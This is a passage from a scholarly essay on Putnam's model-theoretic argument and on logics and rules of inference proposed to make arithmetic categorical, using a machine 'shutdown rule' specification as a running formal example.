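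Support for the third premise begins with set theory. ZFC implies Cantor's theorem that the real numbers are uncountable, yet by the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem ZFC has a countable model if it has any model. Skolem pointed this out in 1922. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* explains that this is not a contradiction, because the formula for "uncountable" has a different meaning in the countable model. A set is uncountable if no function pairs its members off with the natural numbers. In the countable model, "no function" covers only the functions that belong to the model, and the function that pairs the model's real numbers with its natural numbers lies outside it.

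So the axioms of set theory don't exclude a countable interpretation, and Putnam added that the rest of science doesn't either. Suppose people could measure countably many physical magnitudes at every point with rational coordinates, as accurately as they liked. The downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem lets us shrink a model while keeping any countable collection of its objects and all the relations among them, so we can keep every measurement and still get a countable model.

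The fourth premise is the just-more-theory objection. Putnam introduced it in reply to the causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection with its use. He wrote that adding this theory to the rest of science "is just adding more theory". A model can swap cats and dogs, so that "cat" refers to dogs, and reinterpret every other word to match. "Causes" is reinterpreted too, so the sentence "cats cause our uses of the word 'cat'" is still true in this model. That sentence could rule out the swap only if some "metaphysical glue", as Putnam called it, had already attached "causes" to the right relation.

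The same objection applies to second-order axioms. Dedekind's theorem excludes the clock with nonstandard ticks if set variables range over every subset of the ticks. Adding a note that "every subset" really means every subset only adds another sentence, which also has a Henkin reading. Button (2018), in *Mathematical internal realism*, turns this into a regress. Nobody is born with the general concept of number, so people must acquire it and be able to show one another that they have it. Suppose they acquire it by learning PA2. PA2 fixes the numbers only for someone who already grasps the full semantics, and explaining how people grasp that semantics requires a theory of power sets, which again needs an intended semantics. If each theory makes sense only to someone who has mastered the next, nobody could learn any of them. Button also considers the reply that people pick up these concepts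 from informal practice, and objects that this does not explain how the practice selects one structure up to isomorphism.

### Measurement and the axiom of constructibility

Different sentences are true in different models of set theory, so it matters which model a mathematician is describing. Putnam proved a theorem about one sentence that is true in some models and false in others, Gödel's axiom of constructibility.

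Set theorists write the axiom as V = L. V is the universe of all sets, in which each layer contains every subset of the layer before. Gödel's L also grows in layers, but each new layer contains only the subsets of the previous layer that some formula defines, possibly using members of that previous layer as parameters. V = L means that every set is in L. In 1938 Gödel used L to show that the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are consistent with the other axioms, if those axioms are consistent. He later believed that V = L is false, and many set theorists share his intuition.

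Button's *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* describes an idealised experiment that might show it is false. Toss a coin infinitely many times, and let s be the set of all n for which the nth toss lands heads. Because the tosses are random, we have no reason to expect a formula to define s at any layer, so s might lie outside L. Sets of natural numbers can also encode real numbers, so an endless series of measurements might produce a real number outside L.

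It follows from Putnam's theorem that even this wouldn't settle the question. For any countable set of real numbers, there is an ω-model of ZF plus V = L that contains them all. (ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and an ω-model is one whose natural numbers are the standard ones.) He argued like this:

1. A single real number can encode a countable set of them, so it is enough to find a model for each real s. A single real number can also encode a countable ω-model.
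2. The theorem then has the form "for every real s there is a real M such that …", where the rest mentions only s, M and natural numbers. By a result of Joseph Shoenfield, a sentence of this form is true if it is true in L.
3. To check that it is true in L, take any s in L. L itself satisfies ZF plus V = L and contains s, so by the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem there is a countable model that does the same. By Gödel's work, this countable model belongs to L.

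Let s encode the correct value of every measurable magnitude at every point with rational coordinates, and suppose that s really lies outside L. There is still a model of our whole science that contains s, gives every magnitude its correct value, and makes "every set is constructible" true. The model's layers of L include an endless descending sequence, which the model itself doesn't contain, and s appears only among those nonstandard layers.

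The shutdown rule is a simpler case of the same thing. Suppose a log recorded the machine as on at tick 0, tick 1 and every other tick that anyone could count to. The sentence "the machine is off at some later tick" would still be consistent with the log, since the machine might be off at the nonstandard tick c. Putnam's result is more surprising because his model contains no nonstandard numbers, so the result would still apply to an author who had somehow fixed the numbers.

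Putnam concluded that if only theory and measurement determine which models count as intended, and our theory implies neither V = L nor its negation, then V = L is true in some intended models and false in others, so it has no determinate truth value. He thought similar arguments applied to the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis.

One might object that operational constraints should include what instruments would have shown as well as what they do show. A particle detector could have stood r centimetres further to the left, for any real number r, so there are uncountably many possible reports. Putnam answered that nobody could know r except to within some rational margin. There are only countably many facts about what would probably happen, within a given margin, if someone acted in a given way, and a model can agree with all of them. He then repeated the just-more-theory objection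 that "would have" also needs interpreting, and a model can interpret it so that the conditionals our theory implies are true.

Bays (2001) finds mathematical and philosophical mistakes in Putnam's argument and thinks they are closely related. The mathematical mistake is in step 3 of his proof. The downward theorem applies only to models whose domain is a set, and L is too large to be a set. If the theorem did apply to L, ZF would prove that ZF has a model, and hence that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't prove this unless it is inconsistent. Button explains that one can repair the proof by assuming that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the layers of L below it form a set-sized model of ZF plus V = L.

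Bays argues that the extra assumption puts Putnam in a dilemma. A realist who accepts only ZF can reject the assumption and so reject the theorem. A realist who accepts the assumption believes a stronger theory than ZF, and needn't worry about strange models of ZF. Button agrees that this is a real difficulty for the argument about V = L, but shows that the argument about countable models avoids it. That argument needs only the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which follows from very weak axioms. By this theorem, every consistent theory in a countable language has a countable model. A realist who believes her theory must also believe that it is consistent, and therefore that it has a countable model. She can add "my theory is consistent" as a new axiom, but then the same reasoning applies to the enlarged theory.

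V = L is also a vulnerable example because a realist can add an axiom that contradicts it. Luca Bellotti suggests an axiom that a certain very large cardinal exists, which implies that V = L is false. Putnam had objected in advance that a realist can't settle a question of fact by stipulation. But a realist who adopts such an axiom may think that she has discovered something, and Putnam's conclusion depended on our theory leaving V = L open. This leaves the narrower claim that measurement can't refute V = L if theory doesn't. Countable models are harder to exclude, because no first-order axiom rules them out.

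### Theories that cannot be false

Putnam next applied the argument to physical science. He considered an ideal theory, one that predicts every observation correctly and has every other virtue scientists look for. Metaphysical realists, as he uses the term, believe that even this theory might be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out Putnam's case against the realist. The ideal theory is consistent, so it has a model. If the world is infinite and the theory implies that it is, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems give a model the same size as the world. The push-through construction then turns this into a model made up of the world's own objects, so the theory is true of the world under that interpretation. Putnam's own version also ensures that the names of observable things refer to those things and that every observation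 sentence keeps its correct truth value. A realist who still thinks the theory might be false has to explain what is wrong with this interpretation.

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) includes a malicious joke that fits the result well. In it, a theorist complains that a critic with a supposed counterexample has misinterpreted his words, because he intended them to have no counterexamples.

### Putnam's way out

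Putnam thought the mistake was to look for an interpretation at all. The moderate realist first describes understanding a language as knowing how to use it. She then asks which of many models the language is about, where the models are all "out there" whether or not anyone describes them. Her account of the use is already complete, but she still thinks something is missing. Putnam concluded, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

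His alternative starts from intuitionism, a school of mathematics that explains meaning through proof. For an intuitionist, understanding a sentence means being able to recognise a proof of it, and asserting that a model exists means asserting that someone can carry out a certain construction. The model comes with the description that specifies it, so nobody has to attach words to it afterwards. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* traces this idea in Putnam to the British philosopher Michael Dummett.

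Putnam wanted to keep the intuitionists' account of understanding without their restrictions on classical mathematics, and to extend that account from proof to evidence in general. On his view, people understand a language because together they have mastered an evolving network of procedures for verifying its sentences. They can then truly say that "cat" refers to cats, and that a model in which the word refers to dogs is unintended because they don't intend to call dogs cats. A moderate realist can use the same words, but she thinks every language needs an interpretation from outside, so she faces the original question again about the language those words belong to.

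This position requires Putnam to give up the idea that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. He accepts that there are "soft facts", which depend partly on people's interests and decisions, and suggests that whether V = L may be one of them. If extraterrestrials had a successful mathematics that rejected the axiom of choice, he would not call them mistaken. Another difficulty is that a proof establishes a single sentence once and for all, while scientific evidence comes in degrees, usually bears on whole theories, and may be overturned later. Putnam acknowledges these differences but only outlines how verification in science could play the role that proof plays in mathematics.

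The shutdown rule illustrates the drawback of Putnam's position. Someone can verify that the machine has stopped, but no amount of watching can verify that it never will, and if no program governs the machine, there may be nothing to prove it from either. Most people would still think that the machine must either stop or run for ever. Putnam allows classical logic, so he can let them assert this, but only as what he calls a nonselective disjunction, one that people may assert without being able to establish either half. This probably doesn't capture what someone writing a safety rule had in mind, because she cared about what the machine would do, whether or not anyone could find out.

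Putnam eventually abandoned this position, as Button notes, but he kept using the argument. Reynolds, in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, defends a later version that Putnam directed against indirect realism, the view that people perceive the world only through inner representations. Hodesdon, in *The metaphysics of the model-theoretic arguments*, thinks that even the original arguments were meant to do more than refute realists. On her reading, Putnam wanted to show that the debate between realism and its rival is defective, and that philosophers should undercut it rather than take sides.

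### The charge of begging the question

Critics have concentrated on the fourth premise, that every further constraint becomes part of the theory. Many think this premise assumes what Putnam has to prove. The overview in PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* lists Bays, Michael Devitt, Bob Hale and Crispin Wright among them. Causal theorists claim that causation itself, not the sentences of their theory, fixes reference. Putnam can reinterpret the word "causation", but Button and Walsh point out that if causation does connect "cat" with cats, his reinterpretation is just a misinterpretation. Lewis defends a different constraint in the same way. He holds that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what words refer to.

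The complaint is fair up to a point. Every statement of a constraint has deviant models, but that doesn't show that the constraint itself has no effect, just as misreading a bridge's weight-limit sign doesn't weaken the bridge.

The causal theorist's reply to Putnam is weaker in mathematics, where Putnam began. Causal theorists can point to actual interactions between speakers and cats, but speakers don't interact with the set of all subsets of the natural numbers. Button and Walsh find it much less obvious what could make "27" refer to 27. Someone who defends the full reading of PA2 by explaining what "full" means has offered only statements, and Putnam's objection applies to those as he intended.

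van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, observes that Putnam's text contains several arguments against several positions, depending on how one construes it. In the reading offered by Douven (1999), in *Putnam’s Model-Theoretic Argument Reconstructed*, the just-more-theory move is legitimate and the whole argument is valid. Pérez Otero (2002), in *Reasoning about Non-Actual Possibilities*, lays out its structure. Douven's realist believes that any empirical theory might be false, however good it is, that truth is a correspondence between words and the world, and that the theory of how words refer is itself empirical. Douven derives a contradiction from these beliefs:

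1. The realist thinks that causation, or some other natural relation, fixes what words refer to. This theory of reference is empirical, so it might be false. Suppose that it is.
2. Then nothing marks out one correspondence between words and the world as the intended one.
3. If nothing does, a theory is true as long as it is true under some correspondence or other.
4. Every consistent theory is true under some correspondence, provided that the world is infinite and the theory allows it to be.
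5. The theory of reference is consistent, so it is true. But we supposed that it was false.

On this reading, Putnam treats the causal theory as a mere set of sentences only after supposing that it is false. The resulting contradiction discharges the supposition, so the argument as a whole doesn't depend on it.

Pérez Otero objects mainly to the third step, because a realist has no reason to accept that any correspondence will do when nothing selects one. If nothing settled which town a map was of, the map wouldn't become accurate just because it happened to fit some town. He adds that even a realist who accepted the step for the actual world shouldn't extend it to every possible world, because the difference between being true and merely having a model would then be a lucky accident. He also questions the first step. Scientists could in principle have found evidence against "Water is H2O",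 but many philosophers hold that if it is true, it could not have been false. So a theory can be open to refutation even if there is no possible situation in which it is false.

The objection to the third step is hard to answer, but Putnam may not need Douven's derivation. Pérez Otero also discusses a simpler reading by Jussi Haukioja, on which Putnam, like the realist, doesn't believe that a theory is true whenever some model makes it true. On this reading, Putnam claims that the realist cannot deny this consistently with her other views. The realist must then explain how she can deny it, which she may well be able to do for "cat", but "every subset" is harder.

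### Whether the argument undermines itself

Putnam's argument depends on model theory throughout. Button and Walsh survey two further objections, both concerning whether a sceptic about meaning is entitled to use model theory.

Thomas Tymoczko, Adrian Moore and Button have each developed the objection that the sceptic can't describe the deviant model without showing that it isn't the intended one. Suppose a sceptic tells the person who wrote the shutdown rule that her clock may contain c, a tick that no finite number of steps from 0 would reach. If her words had that interpretation, "a finite number" would cover c, since c is a number like any other in that model. The sentence "no finite number of steps reaches c" would then be false when she said it. But she understood it as a true description of c, so her words don't have that interpretation. The same goes for a countable model of set theory.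 If we were talking about such a model, our word "countable" would mean countable-in-the-model, and the model as a whole is not countable in that sense. All three philosophers took inspiration from Putnam's own argument about brains in vats.

It doesn't help a sceptic to suggest that our words have some nonstandard interpretation we can't describe, because "nonstandard" is one of our words too. She could correctly point out that a speaker with a nonstandard concept of "finite" would reason the same way and feel equally reassured, but she would again be using the ordinary concept to say so.

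The other objection, due to Bays, Hartry Field and Paul Benacerraf, is that first-order logic already presupposes the concept of finiteness. Its formulas and proofs must be finite, as defenders of the full second-order reading also point out. The definition of truth in a structure works step by step from shorter formulas to longer ones. The compactness theorem, which produced the deviant clock, is about the finite parts of a theory. If "finite" had no definite meaning, neither would "formula" or "proof", and the sceptic couldn't rely on any of the theorems she uses to raise her doubt.

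Both objections are strong against someone who seriously believes that "finite" has no definite meaning and argues for this from model theory. But a sceptic can reply that she asserts no such thing and is only assuming the moderate realist's picture to show that it leads to absurdity. The realist accepts model theory, uses it to explain what reference is, and holds that only natural facts about people could select one model. The sceptic borrows all of this, including the realist's understanding of "finite" and "countable", and derives a conclusion that neither of them can believe. Putnam agrees that the realist understands "finite", but asks how this is possible if the realist's account of understanding is correct.

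This reply works, but the realist can choose which of her assumptions to give up, and it need not be the one Putnam wants her to. She might decide that natural facts select a model after all, without anyone having to state them. Or she might keep to statements and argue about which concepts everyone in the dispute already shares. The point about first-order logic supports her here, because anyone who writes a first-order specification relies on "finitely many" to settle what counts as a sentence or a proof. It would be odd to accept the notion for strings of symbols and reject it for ticks of a clock. She could therefore ask to use "finitely many" openly, as part of the logic, without claiming to grasp "every subset".

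## Logics between first and second order, and rules of inference that fix the numbers

In the intended model of the shutdown specification, every tick has finitely many ticks before it, whereas the deviant tick c has infinitely many. A specification can therefore exclude c without mentioning every set of ticks. Several extensions of first-order logic are strong enough to exclude c but weaker than full second-order logic. Another option is to keep the specification's sentences unchanged and add a rule of inference with infinitely many premises.

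### A quantifier for "finitely many"

The most direct extension adds a quantifier F, where "Fx φ(x)" means that only finitely many objects satisfy φ. PA then gets one new axiom:

∀x Fy (y < x)

A nonstandard number has infinitely many numbers below it, so the axiom is false in any model that contains one. PA with this axiom is therefore categorical. Speitel (2024), in *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*, points out that the logic is still first-order in that its variables range only over objects. But it isn't compact, and it has no complete mechanical proof system, for the same reason that full second-order logic has none.

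A predicate with the fixed meaning "finitely many steps from zero" does much the same, as does treating 0 and S as logical symbols. Button and Walsh cite Stephen Read's complaint that such moves only shift the problem from the axioms to the semantics of the logic. For example, suppose a reader calls a set of ticks finite whenever some tick comes after all of its members. In the intended model, this use is correct. In the deviant model, the same reader will call the set of ticks before c finite and will accept the new axiom. The reader has misread F, but nothing in the axiom would correct the mistake.

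One could also keep second-order logic's set variables and drop its set quantifiers. The induction axiom then contains a free variable X and counts as true when it holds for any subset whatever. Button and Walsh regard this as only a change of notation, since the reader still has to supply the meaning of "any subset".

### Comparing sizes, and endless disjunctions

Härtig's quantifier expresses that there are exactly as many φ's as ψ's. It lets us exclude the nonstandard number c with the axiom that if there are as many numbers below x as below y, then x = y. This axiom is true of the ordinary numbers but fails in the deviant model, where there are as many numbers below c + 1 as below c, even though c and c + 1 are different. The pairing matches c with 0, each standard number n with n + 1, and every other number with itself.

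Button and Walsh object that a person needs a general grasp of cardinality to understand this quantifier. The pairing just described treats standard and nonstandard ticks differently, so no formula of the specification defines it, and PA proves that no definable pairing could match the same two collections. The axiom therefore excludes c if "as many as" means that some pairing exists, definable or not, but not if only definable pairings count.

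A third logic allows "and" and "or" to join countably many formulas. The new axiom is an infinitely long sentence:

∀x (x = 0 ∨ x = S0 ∨ x = SS0 ∨ …)

Every part of the disjunction is false of c. In this logic an engineer could write the shutdown rule without quantifying over times, as "off at 1, or off at 2, or off at 3, …". Button and Walsh object to the dots, because a person has to know how the list continues, and knowing that seems to be the same as grasping the sequence of natural numbers.

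### The circularity charge

In *Philosophy and Model Theory* (2018), Button and Walsh turned these complaints into a general argument, which Speitel discusses at length. The argument is aimed at Putnam's moderate realist, who has to explain how anyone can think about the natural number structure.

1. In a compact logic, the construction that produced c always works, so no theory of arithmetic in it is categorical.
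2. Proofs of the ordinary kind have finitely many premises. If such proofs captured everything that follows in a logic, the logic would be compact.
3. So in any logic that makes arithmetic categorical, some consequences escape every system of ordinary proofs. Its users have to explain "follows from" by describing the logic's intended semantics.
4. That description uses mathematical concepts, such as finiteness, that are at least as hard to account for as the numbers themselves.

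The first two steps are mathematics, and the dispute concerns the other two. Even if they are right, the charge doesn't make all these logics equally bad. Full second-order logic presupposes the concept of "every subset", which was already in doubt for independent reasons. The quantifier F presupposes only the concept of "finite", which anyone who writes down a first-order formula has already used. The charge is no objection for an engineer who never doubted that concept and only wanted a formal way to express it. It does count against the moderate realist, who promised to explain how people come to have such concepts.

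### Operations that a computer can carry out

Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no countable nonstandard model of PA has computable addition, which suggests a different kind of constraint. Addition in a countable model is computable if the elements can be labelled 0, 1, 2 and so on, in some order, so that a single program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum. The proof uses a nonstandard number to store more information than a program could compute.

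1. Number all the programs. No program can answer "yes" for every program that halts with output 0 and "no" for every program that halts with output 1, even if it may answer as it likes for the rest. If there were such a sorter, we could write a program that runs the sorter on itself, outputs 1 if the answer is "yes", and outputs 0 if it is "no". The sorter would be wrong about that program.
2. PA proves that for every t there is a number a that records the first t steps of the first t programs: the ith prime divides a exactly when program i halts within t steps with output 0. In a nonstandard model, let t be the nonstandard number c. A program that really halts does so at an ordinary step, before c. So if it halts with output 0 its prime divides a, and if it halts with output 1 its prime doesn't.
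3. Suppose addition were computable. To find out whether a prime p divides a, a program could search for an element q such that p copies of q, plus one of 0, 1, …, p − 1, add up to a. Division with remainder guarantees that the search succeeds, and p divides a exactly when the remainder is 0. This would give us the sorter that step 1 excludes.

So if a specification requires "+" to stand for a computable operation, its clock has to be standard. This requirement also rules out uncountable models, because there aren't enough labels for their elements. Button and Walsh call this the most mathematically interesting of the intermediate proposals, but they doubt that anyone can explain "computable" independently of arithmetic. An operation is computable if some program returns the answer after finitely many steps, and someone who counts c steps as finitely many will find that the schoolbook method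 can add c to c.

The additions people perform can't replace a definition of "computable" in showing which model they mean. People have only ever added fairly small numbers, and the deviant model agrees with the intended one about those.

### The ω-rule

The ω-rule takes the truth of φ for each numeral as its premises and allows the conclusion that φ is true of everything:

φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … ⊢ ∀x φ(x)

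PA with the ω-rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic. PA already proves every true equation between numerals and refutes every false one. A true sentence that begins with "there is" has a true instance, and one that begins with "for all" has only true instances, so the ω-rule lets us derive each truth from shorter truths.

True arithmetic still has nonstandard models. The mathematician John Baldwin and the philosopher Constantin Brîncuş start from this fact in *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in L_{ω_1,ω}* (2026). They note that logicians have known since the 1930s that the classical ω-rule settles every arithmetical sentence without making the theory categorical.

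For the shutdown specification, the rule's effect depends on how we impose it. If we only require a model to make true everything that follows from the specification with the rule's help, we don't exclude the machine that stops at c. The specification doesn't imply that the machine is on at 0, on at 1, and so on, so we never have the premises needed to apply the rule, and the compactness construction works as before.

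Alternatively, we can require the rule to preserve truth inside the model, so that whenever all the premises of an instance are true there, the conclusion is too. The machine that stops at c violates this requirement, because it is on at 0, 1, 2 and every other tick with a numeral, but the conclusion "it is always on" is false. In a model that meets the requirement, a machine that obeys the shutdown rule must be off at some tick that a person could count to.

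Such a model may still contain nonstandard ticks, but deleting them doesn't change the truth value of any sentence in the specification's language, because any "there is" sentence that is true in the model already has a witness among the standard ticks. Whoever writes the shutdown rule therefore doesn't need categoricity, but only needs the ω-rule to preserve truth for formulas that contain Off.

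### The inferential ω-rule

Baldwin and Brîncuş do want categoricity, and they get it by changing which formulas the rule covers. They start from inferentialism, the view that rules of inference give logical words their meaning. Rudolf Carnap had shown that the ordinary rules for "for all" don't fully fix its meaning. Someone could take "everything is F" to mean "everything is F and b is G", and all the ordinary inferences would still be sound.

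The new rule distinguishes the constants in the vocabulary, which for arithmetic are the numerals, from auxiliary constants that we may add to name any other elements of a model.

- **Introduction:** if φ(n, d) is true for every numeral n, infer ∀x φ(x, d). Here d may be an auxiliary constant.
- **Elimination:** from ∀x φ(x, d), infer φ(e, d) for every constant e, auxiliary ones included.

Together, the introduction and elimination rules make "for all" true exactly when every numeral instance is true. They also rule out nonstandard numbers. Suppose a model contains a nonstandard number d, and let φ(x, d) be the formula x ≠ d. Each of 0 ≠ d, 1 ≠ d, 2 ≠ d and so on is true. By the introduction rule, everything is different from d. By the elimination rule, d ≠ d, which is false. So the rules don't preserve truth in the model, and Baldwin and Brîncuș count it as inadmissible.

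This argument does not use induction. The theorem covers PA, but also Robinson's Q, a much weaker theory with no induction axioms, and even a theory of successor alone. The argument needs a smallest model, one that has a copy inside every other model of the theory, and a name for each element of that smallest model. The names matter because the rule has nothing to apply to without them. For example, the theory of an infinite set with no named elements has models of every infinite size. If we add countably many constants and axioms saying that they all name different things, the theory becomes categorical.

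These examples suggest that the rule excludes everything that lacks a name in the original vocabulary. The infinite disjunction "x is 0, or 1, or 2, …" had the same effect, and Baldwin and Brîncuş prove, for a related rule, that infinitely long proofs can replace infinitely long sentences.

### Whether the rule is "just more theory"

Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026), in *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics*, use the theorem to answer the circularity charge. Button and Walsh had assumed that every logic strong enough for the purpose needs a semantic explanation. The inferential ω-logic uses rules instead of a semantic explanation, and stating them requires only the notions of a finite and a countably infinite set. Neither notion is arithmetical or involves order or induction. Baldwin and Brîncuş therefore call the logic "more theory" but not "just more theory",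 since it doesn't presuppose the concept it is supposed to secure.

They use Dedekind's definition of finiteness, by which a set is finite if every one-to-one map of the set into itself is onto. They call a set countable if it is infinite and each of its proper subsets is either finite or the same size as the whole.

These definitions avoid mentioning numbers by quantifying over every map and every subset, which is the kind of generality that made second-order logic suspect. One map on the ticks before c sends each standard tick to the next one and leaves the others where they are. It is one-to-one and sends nothing to 0, so by Dedekind's definition there are infinitely many of these ticks. But no formula defines this map, and PA proves that every definable one-to-one map of these ticks into themselves is onto. A reader who understands "every map" in Henkin's way will therefore call the ticks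 before c finite.

A second difficulty seems to me more serious.

Suppose the vocabulary includes, from the start, a constant for every element of a countable nonstandard model of PA. The rule then has a premise for every element of the model, so it preserves truth there, and the nonstandard numbers survive. This vocabulary has countably many constants, just like the intended one, so cardinality doesn't distinguish the two. To get the theorem, one has to use only the numerals, which are the terms formed by writing S in front of 0 finitely many times. This choice is built into the proof, which matches the constants with the elements of the standard model.

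Baldwin and Brîncuş reply that the circularity charge can't extend to finiteness or to the step-by-step definition of formulas, because first-order logic uses both in its own grammar. If that is right, both sides can accept "numeral" and their claim stands. The position is reasonable, and it improves on Dedekind's theorem, since "every numeral" assumes far less than "every subset". But a sceptic who questions "finitely many" for ticks will also question it for pen strokes. The same concession would also clear the quantifier F of circularity, as Baldwin and Brîncuş recognise when they say that their argument also justifies Speitel's logic and Härtig's quantifier.

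Their account of how people understand the rule supports the same conclusion. They argue, from work in cognitive science, that children acquire the idea of an endless sequence as they learn to count, and can therefore grasp the rule's premises, which are that each object in the sequence has a certain property. This is plausible, but it explains the rule through the number sequence, which the logic was not supposed to rely on.

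They also give a more radical answer, which they take from Carnap. A question such as "how can we pick out the natural number structure?" makes sense only inside some framework of concepts and rules. Inside ordinary set theory, we can answer it easily by constructing the structure and then considering everything isomorphic to it. Putnam could agree with much of this, since he also thought it a mistake to look for an interpretation from outside. But set theory, if it is consistent, has models in which the constructed "numbers" include nonstandard ones. For Carnap this is harmless, because he rejects the question of which model we are in. A moderate realist who thinks the question is a good one will feel that he has not answered it.

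The logic has a clear advantage over second-order logic because it decides fewer questions. Someone who only wants a standard clock needn't adopt a logic that also settles the continuum hypothesis.

### Whether anyone can follow the ω-rule

Putnam's objection applies to constraints that people state, but it might not apply to rules that they follow, because following a rule doesn't consist in accepting another sentence. In *Inferential Quantification and the ω-Rule*, Brîncuş (2024) argues that inferentialists should accept infinitary rules for the quantifiers if people use such rules in their reasoning. Most philosophers think people can't use them, because nobody can work through infinitely many premises.

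The philosopher Jared Warren disagrees, arguing in *Infinite Reasoning* (2020) that people can, and perhaps do, make inferences from infinitely many premises. This requires only an ability to perform the inference, not writing out an infinitely long proof or having powers that no computer could have. He supports the claim with theories of what inference is and with apparent examples.

Warren uses the ω-rule to explain why arithmetic is determinate. He takes the rule to be open-ended, meaning that people would keep accepting its instances however their language grew. Suppose our numbers formed a nonstandard model M, and we added a predicate for "is a standard number of M". The predicate is true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so by the rule it is true of every number. But that conclusion is false in M, so M can't be what we were talking about. Baldwin and Brîncuş reply that this predicate has no place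 in arithmetic, and that philosophical argument can't replace a mathematical proof of categoricity. Still, they and Warren both extend the language so that a formula separates the standard numbers from the rest. Warren does this by adding a predicate for the standard numbers, while Baldwin and Brîncuş add a name for a nonstandard one.

The larger difference is over whether people can follow the ω-rule. Baldwin and Brîncuş are sympathetic to Warren's case, but they agree with Alonzo Church, who thought it clearly impossible to follow such a rule systematically in practice. They take the ω-rule to belong to the theory of formal systems, so it is hard for them to say that the rule escapes Putnam's objection by being something people do.

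Brett Topey challenges Warren on this point in *Can We Follow the Omega Rule?* (2025). According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Topey targets a case that Warren presents as clear, in which people are supposedly disposed to infer a generalisation from infinitely many instances. Any such case has an obvious rival explanation. A person who accepts φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and all the rest has usually noticed a pattern that holds for an arbitrary number, and the ordinary finite rule lets her infer the generalisation from that. To show that she follows the ω-rule, one would need a case where she accepts every instance without any such general reason. It is hard to imagine such a case, since a person considers only finitely many sentences in her life.

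Topey does accept some appeals to rules. In 2021, Topey and Julien Murzi argued that open-ended dispositions to infer give second-order quantifiers their full range, provided that any item could in principle be named. Speitel doubts that this helps with arithmetic, because if it is unclear what "all subsets" of an infinite domain are, proving that the quantifiers must range over all of them doesn't make it clearer.

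Povich (2024), in *The Symbolic Approach to the Omega Rule*, draws on Wittgenstein to treat the rule as part of what gives the symbol "…" its meaning. Nobody then has to survey the premises before drawing the conclusion. This makes the rule less mysterious, but Button and Walsh's question about "etc." still applies, because the dots must stand for all the numerals and nothing else.

A machine might do the surveying instead, since some work in the philosophy of physics has made it plausible that a computer could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, checking 0, then 1, then 2, and reporting at the end. Warren and Waxman (2019), in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, argue that even such a computer wouldn't help explain why arithmetic is determinate. The shutdown example suggests one reason for caution. To trust the report, we would have to know that the computer had gone through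 the standard steps and no others. That requires knowing what counts as a standard step, which was the question about the clock.

### Rules for "infinitely many"

Speitel tries to keep the advantages of rules without asking anyone to follow the ω-rule. He leaves "for all" as it is, on the ground that people already understand it, and introduces a new quantifier, "there are infinitely many". Two patterns of inference govern it:

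- If there are at least n φ's, for every n, then there are infinitely many φ's.
- If there are infinitely many φ's, then there are at least n φ's, for each n.

Speitel proves that only one interpretation of the quantifier makes both patterns valid. If infinitely many things are φ, the first pattern makes "there are infinitely many φ's" true. If exactly k things are φ, the second pattern makes that sentence false, because there aren't at least k + 1 φ's. To fix the numbers, PA then needs only the additional axiom that no number has infinitely many numbers below it.

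This is a reply to the third step of the circularity charge. Button and Walsh assumed that if no proof system captures a whole logic, people can understand the logic only through its semantics. Speitel argues that a set of rules can leave only one notion that fits without yielding every truth about that notion, and his rules do this. A person could reason with "infinitely many" and mean something definite by it, yet be unable to settle many questions about it.

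The first pattern still has infinitely many premises, and Speitel agrees that a naturalist can't adopt it without justification. In arithmetic he replaces it with one that has finitely many: if some relation R puts the φ's in a strict linear order with a first member and no last member, then there are infinitely many φ's. Anyone can perform that inference, and together with the second pattern it also leaves only one interpretation.

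But it does so only with an assumption that Speitel discusses in a note. The reader who calls the ticks before c finite shows why the assumption is needed. Those ticks do have an ordering with a first member and no last, but no formula of PA defines one. So if R has to be a relation that the specification can define, the reader can obey the new rule and still call those ticks finite. Speitel closes this gap by assuming that the meaning of the quantifier depends only on which objects are in the domain, so that the rule has to hold for any relation R on them, whether or not the original language can express it. He acknowledges that there is a real question whether a moderate realist may assume this.

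The infinite version of the rule works because it has a premise for each ordinary value of n and for no other value, whereas the finite version relies on R being allowed to be any relation.

Speitel's final defence is that people can use a notion before it is definite. On his account, a little first-order arithmetic helps to pin down "infinitely many", which in turn pins down the models of that arithmetic, so two notions that are indefinite alone become definite together. He quotes Hartry Field's remark that reasoning could never start if we first had to secure every concept in it. That is surely true of how people learn, and no account of any concept could meet a demand for fully definite starting points. But the reader who restricts R to definable relations also has two notions that fit each other, a deviant "number" and a deviant "infinitely many". Mutual support therefore can't rule out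 the deviant pair unless the person using the rules is already prepared to accept them for relations that her present language can't define.

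## Proving uniqueness inside the language, and the pluralist reply

A person who accepts rules only for relations she can already define cannot exclude a deviant "number" by herself. Two people can do better, because each can borrow the other's words and define relations that neither could define alone. The American philosopher Charles Parsons used this idea in 1990 to argue that the natural numbers are unique. His argument rests on Dedekind's theorem, restated so that speakers can prove it in the language they speak, without mentioning models or deciding what the quantifiers range over. Logicians call a theory with such a theorem internally categorical.

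### Two speakers and one theorem

Parsons imagines two people, Kurt and Michael, who both do arithmetic. We can write Kurt's words for "number", "zero" and "successor" as N₁, 0₁ and S₁. Michael uses the same English words, but we write his as N₂, 0₂ and S₂ to avoid assuming that he means the same by them. Parsons holds that anyone who learns what numbers are accepts induction for whatever predicates she comes to understand, not just for a list settled in advance. So once the two men understand each other, Kurt accepts induction over his numbers for formulas that contain Michael's words, and Michael accepts induction over his own numbers for formulas that contain Kurt's.

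Each believes that his own numbers satisfy the axioms of PA2. Button and Walsh write this as a single formula, PA(N, 0, S):

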